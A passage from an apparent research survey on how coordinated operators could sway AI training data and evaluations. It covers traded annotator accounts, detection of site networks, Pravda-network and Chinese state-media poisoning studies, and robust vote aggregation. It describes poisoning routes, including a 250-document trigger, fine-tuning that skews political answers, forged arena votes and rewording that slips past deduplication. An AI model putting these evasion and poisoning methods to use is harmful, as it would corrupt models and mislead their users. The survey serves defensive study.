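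Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tested several agents, including some that independent experts had designed to avoid detection. The tests caught all of the experts' agents except one, whose designer knew the tests in advance and could practise on the survey. That agent was slow and cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so the researchers reasonably conclude that nobody could make a living this way.

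That cost would not deter someone who wants to change the result. At these prices, an operator would lose about $270 by submitting 52 responses, the most Westwood needed to reverse a poll. The operator would also need 52 accounts and have to get them into the sample. Making fraud unprofitable therefore protects platforms mainly against people who do it for the pay.

Typing tests may also be less useful for preference labels, because choosing between two answers takes one click. A company can ask annotators to explain some of their choices, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues did for 44% of their data. The company could then examine the typing and wording of the explanations, but annotation would be slower.

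### Traded accounts and spam at labelling companies

People already buy and sell accounts at the companies that supply AI developers with labels. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found posts on social media that looked like job offers but came from people trading accounts at Outlier, CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific. European accounts are attractive because they give people in poorer countries access to Western pay.

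Briefly's *AI training is booming*, a summary of press reporting, counts at least 100 Facebook groups offering such accounts, about 40 of which had been removed. It also mentions trading on WhatsApp and Telegram. The companies forbid resale and have safeguards, but duplicate accounts and accounts that hide their location persist. Internal records show that Scale AI, one of the largest labelling companies, had fought this kind of fraud and restricted users from some countries.

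AllMind's *Scale AI's Spam, Security Woes Plagued the Company While Serving Google* summarises an investigation by the magazine Inc., based on internal documents. Between March 2023 and April 2024, unqualified Scale AI contractors on a project for Google's Gemini models submitted gibberish and AI-written text.

These reports describe people who wanted to be paid, and none mentions an attempt to steer a model. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) makes the same point about AI agents in surveys, whose owners are trying to earn a few dollars. Someone who rents a German account to work from Kenya has broken the company's rules and may use several accounts on one device, but they may label every comparison as well as anyone else would.

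Income fraud can bias a model unintentionally. If three of five annotators secretly ask the same chatbot which answer is better, they will share its mistakes and preferences. The Dawid-Skene model would rate them as the most reliable workers, just as it did the three colluders. A test for shared errors would also flag them, and the company could compare their choices with the chatbot's. If the choices match on every kind of question, the annotators were probably saving time. A group with an agenda should make unusual choices mainly on the subjects it wants to influence.

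Someone who wants to steer a model can buy an annotator account on the same market. The account comes with an identity that the company has already checked and perhaps a good work history. If an annotator's working hours, speed, typing and typical errors all change in the same week, a different person may be using the account, and the company could ask for proof of identity again before accepting more labels.

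## Finding one operator behind many websites

Labelling companies and arenas have an account for each contributor, but a developer that scrapes web pages sees only domain names, and anyone can register fifty of those. If fifty sites report the same event, the developer needs to know whether they each looked into it or copied one source. The wording of the pages, the mistakes they share and how the sites are set up can all provide clues.

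### Copied text

Developers already search for copied pages, because repeated text wastes computing power and makes models more likely to memorise it. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) helped make this search routine. The usual method is MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997. The software breaks each page into overlapping sequences, such as every run of five words. The Jaccard coefficient, J, measures the overlap between two pages as the number of sequences in both divided by the number in at least one. The software estimates J with the shortcut that Metwally and colleagues used for network addresses. It puts the sequences in many random orders and records which of each page's sequences comes first in each order. These results form the page's *signature*.

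A crawl of 2 billion pages contains about 2 × 10¹⁸ pairs, too many to compare even by signature. The software therefore divides each signature into b bands of r results and compares two pages only if they agree on an entire band. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) gives the chance of this as

1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses 14 bands of 8 hashes and treats pages as duplicates if their estimated overlap is above 0.8. With those bands, the software compares 92% of the pairs that overlap by 0.8, but only 5% of those that overlap by 0.5.

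Light editing is enough to escape detection. Suppose someone copies an article and replaces one word in ten at random. A five-word sequence stays intact only if none of its words are replaced, which happens 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The overlap is then 0.59 / (2 − 0.59), or 0.42, and there is only about a 1% chance that the software compares the two versions at all. If the copier replaces only one word in fifty, the overlap is 0.82, barely above the threshold.

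A chatbot asked to reword an article will usually change far more than one word in ten, and a translation has almost no sequences in common with the original. Some developers would not compare a translation with its original anyway. For example, *CulturaX* (2023), a public dataset in 167 languages, removes duplicates from each language separately. *DecomposeRL* (2026) reports that MinHash misses paraphrased claims, and adds a second pass based on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings, even if they share few words.

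MinHash also misses articles that copy only part of another. After removing duplicates from a collection of old Polish texts, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) still found that about 6% of 2,944 sampled documents had at least half of their content repeated elsewhere in the collection.

Duplicate text is weak evidence of coordination because it is common on the web. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) flagged 22% of the 5.82 million documents in an ordinary Armenian web collection as near-duplicates. If an operator posts the same article on fifty sites, removing duplicates protects the developer by leaving only one copy. But it also destroys evidence, so a developer who wants to find the operator should first record which sites carried the other 49.

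### Shared mistakes

Without copying, two accurate encyclopedias will agree on most facts but are much less likely to give the same wrong birthplace for the same person. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava turned this idea into a test for copying in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009).

They use three quantities: the chance ε that a site gets a fact wrong, the number n of possible wrong answers, and the chance c that a copier takes a given fact from the other site. If two sites work independently, they give the same right answer with probability (1 − ε)² and the same wrong answer with probability ε²/n. If one copies the other, the probabilities become

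same right answer: c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)²

same wrong answer: cε + (1 − c)ε²/n

Suppose each site errs 20% of the time, there are ten possible errors, and the copier copies 80% of its facts.

| What the two sites report | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies the other | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same right answer | 0.640 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
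| Different answers | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

A shared error is 40 times as likely under copying as under independence, while a shared truth is only 1.2 times as likely. These ratios multiply across facts. Suppose that one pair of sites in 1,000 involves copying, and that two sites agree on 19 facts out of 20. The probability of copying is 0.6% if all 19 are right and 99.6% if 3 of them are wrong.

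To use the test, a developer has to know which answers are wrong, and copying makes that harder to determine. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Two sources copied a third, so a majority vote gives the wrong employer for three researchers. Once their method discounts the two copiers, the vote is right for four of the five. Giving more weight to the most accurate source settles the last one. The method therefore alternates between estimating who copied and estimating what is true.

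An operator could exploit this on an obscure subject. If nearly all the pages about it come from the operator's sites, the software may classify their claims as true and those on the honest pages as false. The developer then needs outside evidence, as a labelling company does when colluders outvote honest annotators.

Popular misconceptions weaken the test because people can pick them up independently. If everyone who errs makes the same error, a shared mistake is only 4.2 times as likely with copying as without it. Incidental slips are better evidence than the claim an operator wants to spread, because sincere believers may also repeat that claim. A wrong date or a misspelt name can survive translation and rewording, since rephrasing an article doesn't require a chatbot to correct it. An operator could also ask for corrections, but would then have to check them.

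Shared mistakes show that two sites have a common source, but not that they have the same owner. If both sites copied a third, they will look dependent even if their owners have never heard of each other.

### Following stories from site to site

Researchers can also group articles by meaning. In *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025) collected 29 million articles from 4,076 news sites over 18 months. They split the articles into 428 million passages of up to 100 words, computed an embedding for each and grouped passages with similar embeddings, which gave them 146,212 stories.

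They then used publication dates to infer which sites were copying from which. If one site repeatedly publishes stories soon after another does, the other site is probably its source. An algorithm called NETINF searches for the set of links between sites that best explains all the stories' dates. It assumes that each site got a given story from exactly one other site, which is a simplification.

This revealed a group of right-leaning sites that present themselves as local news outlets but all belong to one company, Metric Media. But the most common sources of copied stories overall were Yahoo and the Associated Press, a news agency whose customers pay to reprint its reports. Among reliable sites, 60% of copied stories came from other reliable sites. Following another outlet's lead is normal in journalism, so an investigator still needs other evidence to decide which groups are hiding something.

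Hanley and colleagues studied only English-language sites. Embedding models that handle several languages could in principle extend the method to translations.

### Hosting, certificates and templates

Running fifty sites is easier if they share servers, designs and accounts. An operator may put the same visitor-counting code on every site to see all the traffic in one place. The code contains an account number, which stays in the page when a crawler copies it. One security certificate (the file that lets a browser encrypt its connection to a site) can also cover many domains and list them by name.

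In the best-known study of such evidence, *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020) trained software to tell disinformation sites from genuine news sites, a slightly different problem from finding a shared operator. The software used 33 details of the sites' domains, certificates and hosting, and it worked well on about 1,650 sites that the researchers had collected. Disinformation sites tended to have newer domains, cheaper registrars and mass-market hosting.

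The software did much worse in a five-day live test on 1.3 million sites. Of 100 sites that it had flagged as disinformation, only 5 were. Hounsel and colleagues attribute this partly to disinformation sites being rare and partly to the training data, in which most disinformation sites had already closed but every news site was still running. The test still found two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported.

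Analytics codes can help link sites, even though they did not improve the software's accuracy. The same account number on two sites suggests that one person manages both, but it doesn't show whether either site is honest.

Shared certificates are weaker evidence. Hounsel and colleagues found that genuine news groups often use one certificate for all their subsidiaries, and that cheap hosting companies put unrelated customers on the same certificate. A shared template is even weaker evidence, because thousands of sites may use the same free design.

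An operator can change a template or remove an analytics code in minutes, but to make a new site look old, they have to register its domain years ahead or buy an old one. Technical evidence is therefore most likely to identify operators who were careless or in a hurry when they set up their sites.

### Recognising the same writer

Investigators have long tried to link texts by their authors' habits, such as favourite words or punctuation. Language models have made it practical to also match personal details that the texts reveal. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had a model summarise what each account's posts revealed about its owner, such as jobs, interests and writing style. Their system then searched for accounts with similar summaries and had a stronger model compare the best candidates. If the model's confidence was too low, the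 system made no guess.

In one test, the system tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. With its threshold set so that 99% of its proposed matches were correct, it found 45% of the true matches, compared with 0.1% for an older method. Allowing 10% of proposed matches to be wrong raised this to about 55%. With only 1,000 candidate accounts and the same 10% allowance, the system found 68%.

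Matching worked much better when the accounts had more in common. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split each person's comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them. The system found 3% of the matches when the two profiles shared only one film, but 48% when they shared ten or more. An arena visitor who types two short prompts gives the system very little text to match.

An operator would also be harder to identify than most of the people in these tests. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their own profiles, and researchers removed the links for the test. The users had no reason to invent a different job and home town for each account, as an operator might. Fake accounts can still share the operator's interests and arguments, but nobody has measured how well the method finds them.

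Some people do hide that they run several Wikipedia accounts. Wikipedia's editors call these Sybil accounts *sockpuppets*. *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013) explains that only administrators known as checkusers may look up an editor's network address, so researchers have tried to find sockpuppets by writing style instead.

Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, assembled 23,610 sockpuppet investigations. They first trained a model on about 12,000 investigations, which helped it adapt faster to new ones. For each test case, they then trained it on the short comments that a group's most active account had attached to its edits, and tested whether it could recognise edits by the group's other accounts. The model found 71% of the sockpuppets' edits, and 69% of the edits it flagged were theirs.

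Those figures come from data in which sockpuppets made about a third of the edits. If they made 1% of the edits, only about 4% of the flagged edits would be theirs at the same error rates. Raszewski and De Kock say the method can't replace human investigators. They did not test it on edits that a chatbot had reworded. They also warn that it could expose people with legitimate second accounts, such as editors who would be in danger if they wrote about politics under their usual name.

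Human investigators can combine wording with other clues. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* described more than 400 apparent sockpuppets on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They had posted thousands of times in support of the chipmaker Nvidia and its chief executive, Huang. Six made the same point about chip sales to China in nearly the same words. Dozens had sent a total of more than 100 replies to one supporter of export controls. X listed about 80% of the accounts as American, but nearly all of these carried a warning from X that the location might be wrong.

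Real Nvidia supporters might also repeat a talking point or argue with the same critic, but genuine support for Nvidia doesn't easily explain why the same accounts also backed the Rapid Support Forces, a side in Sudan's civil war. A shared set of unrelated causes can reveal an influence business, just as a shared list of clients can reveal a seller of fake reviews. Identifying the operator is harder than linking the accounts. Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed, while Nvidia says it has tried and failed to identify the source.

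### The Pravda network in training data

The Pravda network is the most discussed case of websites that may be trying to influence AI models. It consists of hundreds of sites that republish pro-Kremlin material, largely machine-translated, for more than 80 countries and regions. Many of the sites are easy to link because several editions share a parent domain. The dispute is about whether the network affects what chatbots say.

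DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, examined one possible route in *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026). It searched Common Crawl for the network's main English site. The archive held 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site provides a *sitemap*, a list of its pages that helps crawlers find them all.

A monthly crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so 40,000 pages are at most 0.002% of it. The network could still account for a large share of the pages about a particular rumour. Developers filter crawled text before training, so a page in the archive may never reach a model.

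To see what a model had learned, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it produced the rest. This was the *base* version of Meta's model, before the training that turns a model into a chatbot. It had learned from text up to December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab could test only older material:

- Common Crawl had archived an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced it almost word for word.
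- The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them.
- Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, were empty in the archive. They load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't run. The model did reproduce a press release from Chinese state television that did not depend on JavaScript.

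A successful completion is good evidence that the model was trained on the text, though perhaps from copies on other sites. A failure is harder to interpret, because Meta may have filtered out the Doppelgänger pages, or they may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to memorise them. A model can also learn a claim without being able to reproduce the article that made it.

DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data, citing the finding that 250 documents can be enough to plant a trigger phrase. That finding is weak support for the conclusion, because most political claims, unlike a secret trigger, have honest pages to counteract them. The completion tests show that Llama memorised some state propaganda, but they don't show that this changed its answers about politics.

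### What chatbots say when they can search

The best-known figure for the Pravda network's effect comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, which reported in March 2025 that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found a much lower figure. The study put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four did both.

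Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own audit is also limited, because they ran it on a single day, in English, and drew the 416 answers from just 13 questions. With so few questions, a different choice could have changed the result considerably.

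All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions, including five taken from NewsGuard. The chatbots cited no Pravda site when asked about three well-known false claims that major news outlets had debunked. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame *data voids*, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. They argue that if the network had groomed the models successfully, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

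Both explanations can be true, because an operator who wants to influence a chatbot would benefit from looking for data voids. Alyukov and colleagues can't rule this out but consider it unlikely here, since the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject.

Neither percentage is strong evidence about training, because chatbots with web search can look up pages while they write an answer. A link to a Pravda site shows that the search found it, but doesn't show that the model learned from it. Asking the same questions with search turned off would help to separate the effects of search and training. A company can block a site from search results immediately, but text that has already shaped a model is much harder to remove.

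Blocking the network's domains would not remove everything that came from them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Most were on Russian and Ukrainian pages, and only 133 were in English. DFRLab did not establish who had added the links. Some editors may have needed a source and not known what the site was.

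### State media beyond its own websites

China provides stronger evidence that coordinated text spreads to other sites and can change a model. The government sends newspapers scripts, which they publish as their own articles. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX for documents that shared long sequences of words with about 530,000 of these articles or with 199,000 articles from a government-approved news app.

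The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, so blocking those domains would have left the other 88% in the data. Some of that 88% may be legitimate pages that quoted an official article.

Waight and colleagues tested the effect on a model by training Llama 2 13B further on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers to Chinese questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Unscripted state media articles on the same events had a smaller effect, which suggests that the scripts' wording mattered, not just their subject.

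Llama 2's earlier training data included little Chinese text, and its training on the scripted articles came in one concentrated batch. The same articles might have less influence when mixed with trillions of words. Waight and colleagues also found that commercial models could complete 3% to 10% of distinctive phrases from state media, a rate at least as high as for ordinary Chinese web phrases, so their training data probably included such text too.

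Their search worked because they already had the scripts. A developer who has identified one site in a network can likewise search for copies of its articles on other sites. This will find pages that reuse the wording but not ones that a chatbot has rephrased.

### What a developer can check across billions of pages

Some of these methods take little enough computation to run on an entire crawl, while others are practical only for a shortlist. MinHash is already used routinely at this scale, and *FOLD* (2026) reports that near-duplicate detection can stay accurate as a collection grows. This would let a developer compare each month's new pages with everything it has already collected. Software can also extract analytics codes from every page as it processes the text.

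Grouping by meaning takes more computation. Hanley and colleagues needed the equivalent of 12 days on one Nvidia A100 chip to group 29 million articles. At the same rate, 2 billion pages would take about 830 days on one chip, or a little over eight days on 100. The actual time may be longer, because a larger collection also contains more stories to compare each passage with. A large AI company could do this, but a small developer might group only pages on subjects that an operator is likely to target, such as elections, wars and medicines.

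| Check | Practical scope | What it tends to miss | Honest sites it may link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MinHash | Every page | Translations and reworded copies | Newspapers that print the same agency report |
| Analytics codes and certificates | Every site | Operators who set up each site separately | Subsidiaries of a news group, clients of one web designer |
| Grouping by meaning | Every page, at a high cost | Networks whose sites cover different stories | Sites that report the same event |
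| Shared mistakes | Selected subjects | Networks that make few incidental errors | Customers of a news agency that made an error |
| Writing and interests | A shortlist | Invented personas and short texts | Sites that use the same freelance writer |

The honest sites in the last column are a serious problem because *syndication*, the licensed reprinting of articles, looks a lot like coordination. Hundreds of newspapers may publish the same Associated Press report within an hour, with the same wording and mistakes. Newspapers owned by one company may also share a certificate and a template.

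Several differences can help a reviewer tell newspapers that share agency stories from a network set up to repeat a message. The newspapers usually credit the agency, name their owner and publish local reports that appear nowhere else. The network may have little material of its own, but its operator could fill this gap with AI-written articles about local weather and sport, so a reviewer would need to check the original material too. Metric Media's sites are a borderline case, since they look like separate local papers but belong to a real company that investigators can name.

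A developer who only wants to count how many sources independently support a claim doesn't have to settle who is honest. Forty reprints of one agency report count as a single source, and so do forty copies on one operator's sites. Proof of a hidden owner matters when the developer wants to exclude the sites altogether, because a mistake would remove a genuine newspaper from the training data.

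## Limiting the influence of undetected groups

Platforms that collect votes and ratings can accept that some groups will escape detection and limit how much those groups can change. Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues call this Sybil tolerance, as opposed to Sybil detection, in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*. Many methods for doing this use *robust aggregation*, which combines contributions so that a limited number of bad ones can change the result only a little. A newer method calculates how many bad contributions the result could withstand, without changing the result itself.

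### Certified corruption budgets

Khosravi and Huo call this number a *certified corruption budget*. An arena would publish it next to a claim such as "model A is better than model B". If the number is 494, either the claim is true or somebody forged more than 494 of the votes on that pair. The arena also chooses an error level, such as 5%, which limits the chance that this either-or statement is ever wrong.

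The method imagines a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on A in every vote. Each vote multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(W − ½)

W is 1 if A wins, 0 if B wins and ½ for a tie, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.2, a win multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.1, a loss multiplies it by 0.9, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If A is no better than B, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so reaching $20 is good evidence that A is better. The 5% limit holds however often people check the standings, whereas an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a number of votes fixed in advance.

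Forged votes can also make the gambler rich, but each one multiplies the wealth by at most 1.1. Changing a loss into a win replaces a factor of 0.9 with 1.1, which multiplies the wealth by 1.22. The method works with logarithms, so each bad vote has a fixed cost:

cost of a forged vote = ln(1 + λ/2)

cost of an altered vote = ln((2 + λ) / (2 − λ))

With λ = 0.2, these are 0.0953 and 0.2007. The tolerance is the evidence left over after passing the test, divided by the cost and rounded down:

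tolerance = (ln(wealth) − ln(1 / error level)) / cost

Suppose A wins 5,500 of 10,000 votes and there are no ties. The logarithm of the gambler's wealth is 5,500 × ln 1.1 + 4,500 × ln 0.9 = 50.08. Subtracting ln 20, or 3.00, for a 5% error level leaves 47.09. Dividing this by ln 1.1 for each forged vote, or by ln(1.1/0.9) for each altered vote, gives a tolerance of 494 forged votes or 234 altered ones.

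A smaller bet of λ = 0.05 would do better here, giving a tolerance of 764 forged votes. But after only 1,000 votes with the same 55% of wins, the smaller bet certifies nothing, while a bet of 0.2 already gives a tolerance of 21. Khosravi and Huo therefore combine 14 bets of different sizes. As votes accumulate, the tolerance for forged votes approaches A's lead in wins over losses, which is 1,000 in this example. They prove that no valid method can do much better when votes are independent and there are no ties.

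If the models or voters change over time, this version supports only the claim that A had an advantage at some point. A second version supports the claim that A has led on average so far. On real votes, it tolerated 3% to 9% fewer forged votes for pairs that could withstand more than 500.

### What the method certified on Chatbot Arena

Khosravi and Huo applied the method to 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. The claim that Llama 3 70B is better than Llama 3 8B could withstand 2,056 forged votes or 1,009 altered ones. That pair had 14,858 votes, and the larger model won 57.7% of them, counting each tie as half a win.

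Three of the 20 most frequently compared pairs could not be certified even assuming every vote was genuine. They were GPT-4 Turbo over Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro over Claude 3 Opus, and Llama 3 70B over Claude 3 Sonnet. The leader's share in these pairs was between 50.5% and 51.2%, too close to half for about 6,000 votes to settle.

A leaderboard compares many pairs of models at once, which creates more chances for error, so each comparison needs stronger evidence. The claim that GPT-4o ranks above Claude 3.5 Sonnet could tolerate 53 forged votes when certified alone, but it failed when the researchers certified all pairs together. Of the 1,963 pairs with votes in the last 120 days of the data, fewer than a third passed this stricter test.

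The researchers also replayed votes from the three uncertified pairs and had a simulated attacker promote the slightly worse model. With 100 forged votes in one burst, a standard confidence interval, recomputed as votes arrived, indicated that the worse model was better in 40% of replays, and with 400 it did so in nearly all. The certificate for forged votes was wrong about 1% of the time.

When the attacker instead changed 100 genuine losses into wins, the certificate for forged votes failed in almost every replay, while the stricter certificate for altered votes still failed only about 1% of the time. A company worried about bribed annotators therefore needs the stricter certificate.

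The method can also handle developers who test many variants and publish the best. In simulations with 27 variants, none better than the opponent, publishing the most successful one produced a false claim 52% of the time. Requiring the gambler to reach 27 times as much wealth reduced this to 2.5%. With a bet of 0.2, this correction lowers the tolerance by only about 35 forged votes, but the arena has to know how many variants the developer may test.

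### What a certificate leaves undone

A certificate doesn't identify attackers, remove their votes or correct the ranking. If 300 forged votes put the wrong model first, that model stays first, and a reader who checks the certificate learns only that the claim has a low tolerance or none. An attacker can also make a true claim lose its certificate. For the two Llama models, 1,986 forged wins for the smaller one would be enough.

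Each certificate uses only direct comparisons between two models. Min and colleagues' strategy raises a model through votes on pairs that don't include it, so the strategy would leave that model's certificates unchanged but still move it up the Bradley-Terry ranking that most people read.

The tolerance is also measured in votes rather than people, so Khosravi and Huo advise considering it alongside the price of an account. Comparisons between the two Llama models made up about 0.8% of all votes, so an operator would need roughly 250,000 chats to vote on that pair 2,057 times. At 100 chats per account and the US price for phone verification given earlier, the accounts would cost about $650, so a tolerance of 2,000 votes is weaker protection than it sounds.

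### Solidago's limits on trust and influence

Solidago, the scoring system behind Tournesol, changes the result itself. It first gives each user a trust score between 0 and 1. Users with an accepted email address start at 1, and everyone else starts at 0 and needs others to vouch for them:

trust = starting trust + 0.8 × (sum of each voucher's trust / (5 + number of people they vouch for)), up to a maximum of 1

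If a fully trusted user vouches for one friend, the friend receives 0.8 / 6, or 0.13, in trust. If the user vouches for 100 fake accounts, each receives 0.008, for a total of 0.76. The fake accounts can then vouch for one another, but Hoang and colleagues prove that a user's vouches can never add more than four times the user's own trust, however many accounts they create.

Users with no trust still get a small vote. For each video, Solidago sets a minimum voting right so that the extra weight it adds never exceeds 2 plus a tenth of the raters' combined trust. If 30 fully trusted people have rated a video, this limit is 5, so a thousand fake accounts would share five votes against 30. If only one trusted person has rated it, the fake accounts share 2.1 votes and outweigh that person.

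Solidago therefore also limits how far any vote can move a score. A plain median can't do this for rarely rated videos, because if only one person has rated a video, the median is whatever that person chose. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, developed a modified median that avoids the problem. It chooses the score z that makes this sum as small as possible:

z² / (2L) + |z − x₁| + |z − x₂| + …

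The x values are the users' ratings. Each rating pulls the score towards itself with the same force, however extreme it is, while the first term pulls the score back towards zero, so F dishonest voters can move the score by at most F × L. Tournesol sets L to 0.1, so if one account with a full vote gives an otherwise unrated video a score of 100, the modified median is 0.1.

Tournesol uses medians of this kind to put different users' ratings on a common scale. For the final score, it uses a similar formula based on the 20% quantile, the level that a fifth of the voting weight falls below. A video that half the voters love and the other half hate therefore gets a low score. Using this quantile probably also makes it easier to lower a video's score than to raise it. A group with slightly more than a fifth of the weight can pull the quantile down, although L still limits how far.

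By September 2024, Tournesol had used Solidago for a year to combine more than 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos. The evidence that it resists attacks comes from mathematical proofs and simulated users. In the simulations, a small L protected the scores when many users were untrustworthy, while a larger L gave more accurate scores when most were honest.

An arena could limit each account's influence in a similar way, but it would need some equivalent of trusted email addresses to stop an operator from gaining more influence by opening more accounts.

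### SumUp's limit on votes from poorly connected accounts

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, by Tran, Min and colleagues, presents SumUp, a system for sites where users declare whom they trust. SumUp uses these trust links to limit fake votes. An operator can create any number of links among their own accounts, but getting each link from an honest person takes some persuasion.

Every vote has to travel along these links to a trusted account called the *collector*, and each link can carry only a limited number of votes. If the limit is one vote per link and ten honest people have linked to the operator's accounts, at most ten of the operator's votes can reach the collector, even if the operator has 10,000 accounts.

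This rule would also block honest votes, because a collector with four links could receive only four votes. SumUp therefore raises the limit near the collector by having the collector hand out tickets, about one for each expected honest vote. Each account that receives tickets keeps one and divides the rest among its links to accounts one step further out. A link can carry one vote, plus one for each ticket that passed along it. The tickets run out far from the collector, so each link there can carry only one vote.

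Tran and colleagues tested SumUp on the YouTube and Flickr social networks and an artificial network, with 100 links from honest users to the attacker. On average, SumUp counted only about one fake vote per link, even when a tenth of honest users voted. When fewer than 1% of honest users voted, as is typical for a single item on a large site, it counted more than 90% of their votes.

These averages assume that the attacker's links are in random places. In a worst-case test, one of the collector's four links led to the attacker, who cast 800 votes against 400 honest ones. After the collector marked those votes as malicious, the attacker could cast only 97 in the next round, and the number kept falling. But the collector can do this only when it can recognise votes as dishonest, as with a vote for a file that contains a virus. It can't tell from a vote for a slightly worse chatbot answer that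 the voter is dishonest.

The researchers also applied SumUp to old votes from Digg, a news site, with its founder's account as the collector. It counted fewer than half of the votes for about 800 articles that Digg had marked as popular. The researchers inspected 30 of these articles and found possible signs of manipulation in half of them, such as an unusual number of voters who had registered that day.

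Some of the uncounted votes were probably honest. About 12% of all Digg votes came from accounts outside the main connected group, most of which nobody followed, and SumUp can't count a vote that has no path to the collector.

*Iolaus* (Molavi Kakhki, Kliman-Silver and Mislove, 2013) gives every connected rater some weight instead of accepting or rejecting whole votes. The paper shows that a useful system of this kind can't make fake accounts completely worthless. A new account linked to two existing users might belong to a real person, or it might be a second account of either user. To guarantee that neither user could gain from creating it, the system would have to give it no weight. Most real people have several such connections, so nearly everyone would lose their vote. Iolaus instead sets a fixed upper limit on what each person can gain.

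Iolaus also ranks each rating against the same person's other ratings, to make bought ratings less effective. A rating then has little effect if it comes from someone who gives everyone five stars or who has rated nothing else. In data from the review site Yelp, only 15% of users had written more than five reviews, so most people a business could bribe would have little influence.

Arenas don't have friendship links, but a labelling company that recruits through referrals has similar links between its annotators. It could limit the combined influence of everyone referred by the same annotator. An operator who bribed annotators with no common referrer would avoid this limit.

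### Recovering good ratings from a dishonest majority

The methods described so far work best when honest contributors hold most of the influence. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) showed that a company can find the best items in a collection even if most of its raters are dishonest, collude and know how the honest ones behave, provided the company rates a small number of items itself.

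Suppose at least 20% of the raters are reliable. They should roughly agree about which items are best, so they form a group that contains a fifth of all raters. At most five separate groups can be that large. Even if dishonest raters make up the other four, the company can compare each group's opinions with its own ratings and choose the group that matches best.

The company's own ratings are essential when reliable raters are in the minority. Without them, dishonest raters could copy the honest group's pattern of ratings but assign the scores to different items. Both groups would look equally consistent, and the data would not show which one was honest. The three colluders who looked more reliable than two honest workers posed the same problem.

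Two raters have often judged none of the same items, so the company can't group them by comparing their ratings directly. The method first looks for a small number of opinion patterns that explain most of the ratings, and uses them to estimate which items each rater would place near the top, including items the rater never saw. It then compares these estimates with the company's own ratings, averages the estimates for the raters who match best, and selects the items they favour.

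Every rater's list of top items has to be the same length. Otherwise, someone who gave top marks to half the collection would have more influence than an honest rater who praised only a tenth of it.

Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the work required of each person doesn't grow with the number of raters. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the amounts are

ratings by each worker: 1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴)

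ratings by the company: 1 / (β × ε²)

Here α is the share of reliable raters, β is the share of items the company wants to keep, and ε is the loss of quality it will accept on a scale from 0 to 1. If the company wants the best tenth of the items and accepts a loss of 0.1, the second formula gives 1,000 ratings, which is feasible. If 20% of the raters are reliable, the first formula gives 12.5 million ratings per worker. The formulas describe how the number of ratings grows and don't give exact requirements, and the researchers say the first is probably higher than necessary. Still, the proof is far from guaranteeing anything about workers who each label a few hundred comparisons.

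The method also assumes that reliable raters share the company's ranking and make independent errors. This is reasonable when raters judge whether code works. For preference labels, it means the company will choose whichever group shares its taste, and an honest group with different values will lose its influence along with the colluders.

### Giving less weight to contributors who agree

Another approach is to reduce the weight of people who agree too often. FoolsGold does this for participants who send similar model updates, and Dong and colleagues' method discounts websites that seem to copy one another. Statisticians use a simple formula for the general problem. If n contributors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they provide about as much information as

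n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent contributors. Fifty accounts with a correlation of 0.8 count as 1.2 people, so the discount removes nearly all the benefit of creating them.

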